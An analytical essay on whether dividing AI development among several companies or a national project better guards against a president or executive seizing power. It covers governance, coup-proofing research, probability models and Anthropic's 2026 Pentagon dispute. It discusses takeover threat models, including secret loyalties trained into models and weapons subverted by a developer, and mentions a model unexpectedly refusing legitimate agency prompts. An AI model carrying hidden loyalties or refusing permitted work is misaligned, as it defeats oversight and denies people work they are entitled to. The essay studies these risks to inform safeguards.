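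Adding companies makes joint refusal harder, because every company has to refuse, while the executive needs only one with a good enough model. This objection leaves most of Forethought's case for keeping several developers intact, because that case depends on developers auditing one another and giving other people capable AI. A company that sells the president a surveillance system can still sell the opposition good legal advice if the government lets it.

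### Influence and command

A defender of separate companies can accept the whole game and still reply that influence over a company, unlike command of a national project, is partial, visible and revocable.

The levers mostly let officials stop, delay or reward what a company does. Officials can use an export letter to take a model off the market, but not to train a secret loyalty into the next one. For that they need the company's engineers, whereas the director of a national project could assign the task to his own staff. Companies can also make a dispute public by suing or talking to reporters. The Harvard Law Review calls the June export order a "secret letter", yet Bloomberg published it four days after Anthropic received it. Inside a national project, the same disagreement might be a subordinate's classified complaint. When Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, Anthropic still had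 its weights, staff and customers, but after a merger there would be no separate company to go back to.

People who think separate companies give little protection expect these differences to shrink as the companies come to depend on the state. The Cairo Review predicts that the labs will need the state's help with chips, power, permits, government sales and access to foreign markets. Officials also gain more influence once they help run the work. Anthropic already had engineers inside the National Security Agency in 2026, and the stronger levers Cheng and Katzke describe include a joint committee of officials and executives to manage a lab.

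Government pressure also becomes harder to see. A company waiting for a permit or preparing to sell shares has good reason not to complain in public. It may do what the government asks without being legally compelled to, and then there may be no order for a newspaper to publish or a judge to strike down.

A company's right to cancel its contract may also give little protection. OpenAI said it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* found this safeguard unconvincing. A company has to detect a breach before it can act on one, and Just Security argues that a company would have no practical way to check how the military uses its model in classified work. Axios' sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough to detect a breach. Even a company that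 found one might hesitate to cancel if it had built data centres expecting government revenue.

The state and AI companies depend on each other, since a military that relies on a model can't easily cut off its maker. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will respond by demanding guaranteed access and the right to override the company. A company's ability to resist would depend on where its revenue came from and what kind of pressure officials used. A company that earned most of its revenue from private customers could probably survive losing its federal contracts, but losing its cloud provider or permission to serve any customers abroad would be much harder to survive.

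## The case that company leaders are the greater danger

A company strong enough to refuse a president may also be strong enough to ignore everyone else, including its own board. Some writers want a government project because they fear the leaders of AI companies more than they fear officials. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

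### A public chain of command

Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon any military has. He finds it "quite plausible" that if private companies build it, one chief executive could overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would already be doing most of their work. Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

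He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman who trusted institutions that had lasted over newly designed ones. The American military could already seize power, but the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented it. By contrast, the special governance structures of AI labs, in his words, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also argues that nobody tries to make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies an arsenal each.

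Forethought shares much of this worry, and its coup report describes a serious risk from company executives even if several companies have similar models. But it also warns that automation could free a president from needing subordinates, just as it frees a chief executive from needing staff. In one of its scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis abroad. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons therefore holds only while people still have to carry out the orders, or if the machines that replace them will refuse the orders people would have refused.

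Aschenbrenner's project also wouldn't necessarily remove the executives he distrusts. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, which would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. One of today's chief executives could end up running it. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, and he doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president didn't know about. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. He is mainly predicting that the government will take charge, whether or not it does the job well.

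Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He may not have thought such a project likely. Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, also quotes him calling a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". The reported remarks add little to Aschenbrenner's argument because they don't mention the danger of a chief executive seizing power, but Altman would lose control under a government project and still sees merit in one.

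Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a different case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They complain that the pursuit of profit has displaced both companies' original missions, and would turn them into public agencies if investors gave up on them. Congress would oversee model development, while local or regional bodies might own the data centres, as they own water utilities. That division would make capture harder, because a faction inside the labs would still need somebody else's compute. But investors have not given up on Anthropic, which raised a record sum in November.

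### Who can dismiss a company's chief

Aschenbrenner's remark about a collapse evidently refers to OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls the company fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

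The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. No court or shareholder overruled them, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. So the episode supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of formal structures. It also shows that the employees had a great deal of power, which they could have used against a chief executive who tried to seize control. Once AI can do their jobs, threatening to resign will no longer protect a chief executive from dismissal or stop one from seizing control.

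In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit still appoints those directors, and they can dismiss Altman, so the formal chain of control looks much as it did in 2023. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whom no president can dismiss, negotiated commitments from OpenAI before allowing the change. If the structure gets in the way of selling shares, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The board is not known to have tried to remove Altman again.

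At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust ultimately has the power to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its trustees elect most of the directors and, according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, can also remove them, so they could install directors willing to dismiss him. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and are fairly independent of the AI industry. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

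An empty seat on the company's board mattered more. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the trust filled four. In early October one of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie. Unless that rule excluded votes on his own dismissal, he could have kept his job in a three-to-three split until the trustees filled the seat.

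Amodei can't use the founders' special voting share alone. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, though he sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such terms to slow hostile takeovers, so the terms might also delay an outsider who gained enough votes.

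Anthropic's trustees may not notice a capture in time to stop it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would depend on directors, who would depend on managers, to tell them that something was wrong. The trust itself might also be vulnerable, because its original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change its terms without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In 2026 loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Nobody is known to have tried to remove Amodei, so Anthropic's structure has never faced the kind of test that OpenAI's failed.

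Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, so he can replace any director who opposes him. The board of X.com, which became PayPal, did replace him as chief executive in 2000, but he lacked a majority there. Mark Zuckerberg is about as secure at Meta as Musk is at SpaceX. Alphabet's board, however, could dismiss Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, especially if the two founders agreed.

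These arrangements support Aschenbrenner's argument. At two of the five companies, nobody inside can remove the chief executive, and at OpenAI the board tried and failed. But a public chain of command doesn't always keep company leaders out. For about four months in 2025, Musk led the Trump administration's drive to cut federal agencies while still running his companies.

### Who can restrain a public project

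A president could probably dismiss the director of a national project at any time, so the director would be much easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg. Protecting the project from the president would be harder. Congress might once have done this by putting the project under a board whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that courts long read a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, broadly enough to protect many such boards.

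The Supreme Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the causes the law required. The Court held, six to three, that this requirement was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his executive power, so that they answer to him and he answers to the voters. It quoted founders who had considered a single executive a better safeguard against monarchy than a council. This reasoning depends on voters being able to remove a president who abuses power, and a president who had captured advanced AI might be able to stop them.

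A board in charge of a national AI project would spend federal money, direct federal staff and probably supply the military, so it would be hard to argue that it didn't hold executive power. The Court left open exceptions for offices without such power and possibly for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, it voted 5–4 to keep a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, in office while she fights her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. But the Court linked any exception for the Federal Reserve to the tradition of the country's first national banks, which an AI project doesn't share. A separate body that only tested models and reported to Congress would have a better chance of keeping some independence.

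Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and report to Congress, never had much protection from dismissal. The law lets a president remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without providing either. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Trump faced no penalty for ignoring the rule, and Congress lost the 30 days it would have had to object.

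Civil service law gives ordinary federal employees more protection, at least on paper. They can usually appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of that board too, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In February 2026 the government's personnel office finalised a rule letting the president remove appeal rights from tens of thousands of jobs that influence policy. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, thinks the *Slaughter* ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, though the ABA Journal notes that other precedents still protect them.

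Suppose an engineer on a national project refuses to help train a model to obey the president above the law. The project fires the engineer, who appeals to a board whose members the president can fire. An engineer at a private company usually has even less legal protection, since most American employers can fire staff without giving a reason. But that engineer can take their skills to a rival, and merging the companies into one national project would leave no rival in the country.

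Congress also controls the money. A project spending tens of billions of dollars a year would need regular appropriations, and refusing them would be a strong check on a slow attempt at capture. It would work less well against a quick one, because a data centre that Congress has already paid for can keep running with little new money. Presidents can also find money elsewhere for a while. During the government shutdown of October 2025, when Congress had not approved military pay, the administration paid the troops partly from unspent Pentagon research funds. The payments were popular and had nothing to do with a seizure of power, but a faction could use the same method to keep soldiers or engineers at work.

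Congressional committees can summon officials, demand documents and hold up nominations if their majorities want to. Secrecy makes this harder. A few congressional leaders learned of the Manhattan Project in 1944 and helped get it funded without telling their colleagues what the money was for. A national AI project could brief more people, but the briefings would add little protection if only the president's allies learned the details.

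Most of the checks that have weakened since 2025 operate inside the executive branch, where a secret project would be and where people would be most likely to notice a capture early. Congress and the courts, the older institutions Aschenbrenner relies on, have kept their formal powers but would have to act from outside, probably with less information. His argument is therefore weaker against a president than against a project director. The House has impeached presidents four times, but the Senate has never convicted and removed one. But a president has to leave after two terms, and no comparable limit applies to Musk or Zuckerberg.

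## Whether dividing control makes a seizure harder

A president who wants to search everyone's messages for signs of dissent needs the cooperation of only one company with a good model. To keep good models away from the opposition as well, the president needs every company to cooperate. Dividing AI development among several companies makes the surveillance easier to arrange but a monopoly on good models harder, so the protection it gives depends on what the faction wants.

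### How many companies a faction needs

Suppose a faction approaches *n* companies, and each independently gives in with probability *p*. If the faction needs all of them, its chance of success is *p*ⁿ. If it needs only one, it fails only when every company refuses, so its chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five companies and a *p* of 0.3, the faction succeeds 0.2% of the time if it needs all five and 83% of the time if it needs only one. A single national project that gave in with the same probability would be captured 30% of the time.

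Many plans lie in the middle. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the military's AI, a faction that wanted control of most of it would need three of them. If each company gives in independently with probability *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least three do is 16%. Needing a majority makes a seizure harder than capturing a single project only when *p* is below one half. If *p* were 0.6, the faction would get three or more companies 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single project that was equally likely to give in.

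All of this assumes that the companies decide independently. But a common cause, meaning one event or pressure that makes several barriers fail together, could affect them all. Examples are a war, a terrorist attack, an emergency law, or trouble at a cloud provider that several companies use. Let *c* be the probability that such an event makes all the companies, or the national project, give in. If a faction's chance would otherwise be *P*, it becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. The table uses *c* = 0.2.

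| What the faction needs | No common cause | With a common cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| The one national project | 30% | 44% |
| Any one of five companies | 83% | 87% |
| Three of five companies | 16% | 33% |
| All five companies | 0.2% | 20% |

These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured *p* or *c*, and how AI companies behaved under pressure in 2026 is only rough evidence of either.

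If a faction must control every company to succeed, having five independent companies instead of one project reduces the risk of a seizure by a factor of more than 100. With the common cause included, five companies only cut the risk by about half, and adding more could not bring it below 20%. So once there are a few companies, making them less dependent on the same suppliers and officials would help more than adding another.

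Forethought recommends that militaries buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, so that no one manufacturer could corrupt enough of them for a coup. But it notes that if all the manufacturers used AI from a single developer to design the weapons, that developer might still be able to subvert them all. An official who counted only the manufacturers might not notice that they depended on the same model.

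The arithmetic also gives some support to Tom Davidson's view that two labs would provide much of the protection. If the faction needs every developer, its chance falls from 44% with one project to 27% with two companies and 20% with five, so most of the gain comes from adding the second company. But if the faction needs only one company, going from one developer to two raises its chance, from 30% to 51% without a common cause.

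### When a project and a company differ in resistance

A national project and a private company probably wouldn't have the same *p*. A president can appoint and dismiss a public project's director, so the project might give in to a president much more readily than a company would. If the project's *p* is 0.6 and each company's stays at 0.3, a faction that needs just one developer still has a better chance of success with five companies (83%) than with the project (60%). Each company's *p* would have to fall to about 0.17 for the five to be as safe as that project, and to about 0.07 for them to match a project with a *p* of 0.3.

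If the faction needs all five companies, each could give in 79% of the time and together they would still be as safe as a single project that gives in 30% of the time. The faction's plan therefore often matters more than whether companies or officials are better at resisting pressure.

Companies also differ in how likely they are to give in, and a faction that needs only one can pick the weakest. If one company gives in 90% of the time and four give in 15% of the time, the average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one gives in is 95%, up from 83% when all five give in 30% of the time.

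When the faction is a company's own leader, that leader does not have to coerce the company, so the risk depends on how many leaders are in a position to try. Suppose the director of a national project had a 2% chance of attempting a capture and succeeding. If five chief executives each had the same chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be almost 10%. Each executive should find it harder to succeed than the director would, because each has four capable rivals, but those rivals would have to reduce each executive's chance to about 0.4% to bring the combined chance back to 2%.

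### Veto players and weakest links

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls a person or group a veto player if policy can't change without their agreement. Adding veto players never makes change easier and often makes it harder. By this definition, a company has a veto over a capture only if the faction needs that particular company. If any one of five companies would be enough, no single company can block the capture by refusing.

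Tsebelis also showed that a new veto player doesn't make change any harder if its preferences fall within the range of the existing players' preferences, because it would accept any change they all accept. Five companies whose leaders want the same contracts and fear the same regulator might therefore offer little more protection than one, even without a war or emergency law pushing them in the same direction. A sixth company with foreign owners, or one that sold nothing to the government, might add more protection than several that resembled the rest.

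The economist Jack Hirshleifer contrasted two ways a group's protection can depend on its members. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, everyone's safety depends on the lowest stretch, which he called a weakest-link problem. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so protection depends on the best shot. A country faces a weakest-link problem if a faction needs only one company to seize power, because every company has to refuse. It faces a best-shot problem if the faction needs them all, because one refusal is enough to stop the seizure.

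Hirshleifer was mainly interested in how much effort people would make. In weakest-link problems, people have a good reason to do their share, because a resident who neglects the wall gets flooded too. In best-shot problems, each person is tempted to leave the effort to somebody else. That temptation could weaken the arrangement that looked safest in the table. If one refusal would stop a capture, each company may hope that another will refuse and suffer the punishment, so *p* could rise as the number of companies grows. Even if *p* doubled to 0.6, however, all five companies would give in only 8% of the time if no common cause affected them.

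The optimistic result about weakest links applies less well to AI companies. The islander gains little by neglecting the wall, but companies competing for a surveillance contract face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by giving in.

### When a rival can check a captured company

If a faction takes control of one company's model, four other companies still have their own. Whether they can stop the faction depends mostly on how far behind they are. Developers with similar capabilities can audit and monitor one another's systems, but not reliably if one of them has a large lead.

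Today a company a few months behind can usually understand its rival's models. That may change if AI takes over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI working under only broad human supervision did 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026, and that the figure had reached 26% by August. The paper then considers full automation, in which better AI would do more research and produce still better AI, but each further improvement would be harder to find. A quantity called *r* measures the balance between these effects, and progress speeds up when *r* is above 1.

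Data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A company three months behind would then lack advances that would take two and a half years to develop at today's pace. Its engineers might therefore be of little use as auditors of a captured rival, even if they were honest, independent and eager to expose it.

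The paper says this may not happen. Research may need more and more compute for experiments, and a large training run can take three months or longer however clever the researchers are. AI could also become superhuman at hacking or mathematics well before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give other institutions more time. The paper adds that spreading capabilities to other people could help preserve existing checks. In hacking, defenders can use AI as quickly as attackers, so a holdout with a slightly weaker model might still help a legislature or a court protect its computers.

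A president could also deliberately create a lead by giving a captured company more chips and electricity while delaying supplies to companies that refused. If a chief executive captured a company, the government would instead have good reason to help its rivals. The same four holdouts might therefore check a chief executive for much longer than a president.

### Rulers who divide their armies

No one has yet captured a country's most advanced AI, so the closest evidence comes from how rulers guard against military coups. Rulers who fear their own generals often divide armed force among rival organisations so that no single one can seize power, a practice called counterbalancing. They may set up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020) that the new force has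 to report to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters would need to seize.

De Bruin assembled the most detailed evidence on whether dividing control of the security forces makes a seizure harder. Her State Security Forces dataset, described in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021), runs from 1960 to 2010. It covers 110 countries and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, according to De Bruin's *6+1 Questions* (2021). She looked at rulers who fell as well as those who survived. Many earlier researchers had looked only at rulers who divided their forces and survived, which made it hard to tell whether the division was the reason.

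*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, or divide armed force among several security forces. But those rulers don't face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Dividing armed force therefore seems to make a coup harder to complete but not to deter officers from trying.

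De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded, to find out why counterbalancing helps. Rival forces might make plotting harder, since their commanders rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. They might also have a reason to fight, since a new regime might disband a presidential guard that had served the old one and can't easily make a believable promise not to. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the second explanation fitted the cases much better. It also says that military strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to coup success, so differences in army strength probably don't explain her results.

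The strategy backfired in Ghana. President Kwame Nkrumah wanted a new militia, separate from the army, to act as a counter to it. The militia's official purpose was to help Rhodesia gain independence. There were also rumours that he would enlarge his guard regiment again. *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups d'État* (The Page 99 Test, 2020) recounts that officers took his plans as evidence that he wanted to replace them. They removed him in February 1966.

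The kind of force seems to matter. De Bruin found that new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, but found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Sierra Leone and Cuba, where counterbalancing went better than in Ghana, had both chosen paramilitary police. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) found that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard created beforehand made capture less likely.

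The link between new forces and coup attempts may not be causal. Rulers who already expect a coup have more reason to create a new force, and they are also more likely to face a coup whatever they do. De Bruin acknowledges she can't rule this out, according to The Strategy Bridge. The beliefs of the officers in Ghana suggest that a new force sometimes provokes a coup attempt, but one case can't show how often.

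Other researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing reduces coup attempts. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, concluded that coup-proofing prevents coups, but his results depended on which forces he counted. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, explains that Powell found no significant effect from the number of ground combat organisations, but fewer attempts and fewer successes where there were paramilitary forces. Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to know whether her more encouraging result, about coup success, would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

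In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argue that dividing an army lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Data from 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for whether the attempts succeeded. The result counts against assuming that every further division makes a seizure less likely, though it would be a stretch to conclude that a country should have exactly two AI companies.

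De Bruin's two findings are also odd when taken together. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 coup attempts since 1950, about one per country every 25 years, of which roughly half succeeded. It argues that plotters act only when they have some assurance of success. If they judged their chances well, counterbalancing should reduce the number of attempts, and the remaining attempts should succeed about as often as before. De Bruin found nearly the reverse. Either plotters underestimate the rival forces, or resentment of those forces causes about as many plots as the forces deter.

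This matters for AI because Forethought hopes that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would try only if it looked easy. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent most attempts. The evidence from coups is discouraging, but it comes from armed officers, who may fear for their jobs or lives if they do nothing. A comfortable official or chief executive might be easier to deter.

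### Coups as coordination problems

Officers deciding whether to join a coup care a great deal about which side will win. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. Officers who expect the rest to support the coup are safest supporting it, even if they dislike it, and officers who expect it to fail are safest opposing it. Singh found that success was strongly associated with the plotters' ability to appear in control and make victory look inevitable.

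The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people can hardly tell whether a coup under way will succeed, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. A radio station can therefore be more useful to plotters than another battalion. The same risk helps explain why conscripts' transistor radios mattered in the 1961 Algiers putsch. Strategic analyst Mitchell Sutton praises Singh's data but notes that the case studies relied mainly on research in Ghana, so the interviews may be a less reliable guide to other armies than the worldwide figures.

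Singh's and De Bruin's accounts can fit together, although they seem to disagree. He treats coordination as central, while she found that barriers to coordination explain little of why counterbalancing works. Plotters who want to look unstoppable need everyone to believe that nobody will fight. A guard force that expects the new regime to disband it has a reason to fight whatever the others do, which makes it much harder for the plotters to convince people that nobody will.

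Singh's account is also a reason to doubt that AI companies would decide independently, since they could influence one another even without an outside event that affected them all. Suppose a faction needs all five companies, and the first gives in with probability 0.3. If its surrender convinces the others that resistance is hopeless, so that each of them gives in with probability 0.8, the faction's chance is 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or 12%. If all five decided independently, each giving in with probability 0.3, the chance would be 0.2%.

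Imitation can also work against the faction. Suppose it needs only one company, but a public refusal by the first makes the remaining four bolder and lowers their *p* to 0.1. The faction's chance falls from 83% to 54%. A company might therefore have a reason to announce its refusal, and a faction might have a reason to approach the most pliable company first.

### What carries over to AI companies

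The most important difference between a presidential guard and an AI company is that the guard protects the ruler. Counterbalancing defends a ruler against the army with rival forces that usually answer to that ruler. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are less established than in the United States. It doesn't cover self-coups, in which sitting leaders seize powers they aren't entitled to. A president attempting one could use a loyal guard against everyone else. Private AI companies might be a better check on such a president, who doesn't appoint their leaders, but the coup data can't show how much better.

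A rival armed force can block a coup partly because its soldiers have physical access to the buildings a faction would want to seize and can stop other soldiers. An AI company can refuse to help, warn people or sell its models to the faction's opponents, but it has no troops, and its staff don't guard those buildings. A rival AI company would have similar access only if its systems were already running inside the armed forces or government offices when the coup began.

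A faction may gain more from one AI company than from one battalion. A battalion can fight in only one place, and once it joins a coup it is no longer available to defend the government. A model can run in many places at once, and the company that supplied it can keep serving everyone else. However, Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

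Coup plotters eventually have to show themselves, and at that point everyone else chooses a side. A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model doesn't need to announce anything until much later. Singh's account therefore applies better to open demands, such as an order to all the companies to cut off the opposition, than to secret plots, where rivals have nothing to react to unless someone looks for the loyalty and finds it.

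De Bruin's explanation of why guards resist probably applies to companies too. A company has a strong reason to oppose a capture that would end in its closure or absorption, and a faction seeking a monopoly would find it hard to convince companies that it would let them survive. A company asked only for a surveillance tool lacks this reason to resist, because it can expect to keep its business and earn some money. Resistance is therefore most likely when the faction needs every company and least likely when it needs only one, which reinforces the pattern in the arithmetic.

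Dividing control can also increase the risk of civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when there is an armed counterweight. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt in 1965 that turned into a civil war. If rival AI developers supplied different parts of a largely automated military, that division could stop a capture but leave two armed sides fighting over the government.

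Ghana's officers moved against Nkrumah because they thought he was about to replace them, and the chief executives of AI companies could see a plan to merge their companies as a similar threat. Most would probably respond with lawyers and lobbyists. But if one whose company had a large lead was already tempted to misuse it, announcing the merger a year in advance would give that person a reason to act before it took effect. Breaking up an existing national project would put its director in a similar position.

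## Whether companies hold out under government pressure

How well separate companies protect against capture depends partly on how readily each one yields to government pressure. The best evidence is how companies have responded to American officials, who have pressed them for help many times since 2001. The officials mostly wanted surveillance, military software or the withdrawal of a product. Hardly any were trying to seize power, so these cases are only an indirect guide to how companies would respond to an attempted capture.

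### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because the company sued. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control. At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July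 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

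Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

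Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. But negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

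Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's social media post within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and someone at the State Department passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". A few of the agencies that Anthropic later sued had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps, but the judge, Rita Lin, found that most of the agencies sued had acted unlawfully. Staff of a national AI project would work under the same president, so the agencies' speed suggests they would be less likely to resist. But dropping a software supplier is routine, and few of the people who did it would have seen it as a matter of conscience.

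The punishment threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026.

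Anthropic avoided much of this because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful in August. In September, a different court upheld a separate designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Morse thought it likely that the full court would rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that a company can refuse the Pentagon and prosper, at least if a judge suspends the government's measures within a month.

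Anthropic also had a product that officials still wanted. In April, while the department was defending the designation in court, Amodei discussed a new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. A company with a weaker model would have had less bargaining power.

### Why officials objected to the limits

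The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Officials also had practical complaints. One told Axios that it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each case with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block a task (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission in real time if it wanted an exception. The worry about unexpected refusals had some basis.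 In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military used a different version.

These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. They don't justify making a contractor stop using Claude if none of its military work involves Claude. Congress is also elected, and it could write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever those limits prohibit, and suppliers wouldn't need to insist on their own.

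The argument also assumes that officials are acting within their powers. In a capture, some would not be, and a supplier's refusal might then be useful because voters had no control over it. But the same independence would let a chief executive withhold a model from a legitimate government for selfish reasons. A contract limit that the company announces in advance, as Anthropic did, carries less of that risk than a right to approve each operation.

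### What the other companies agreed to

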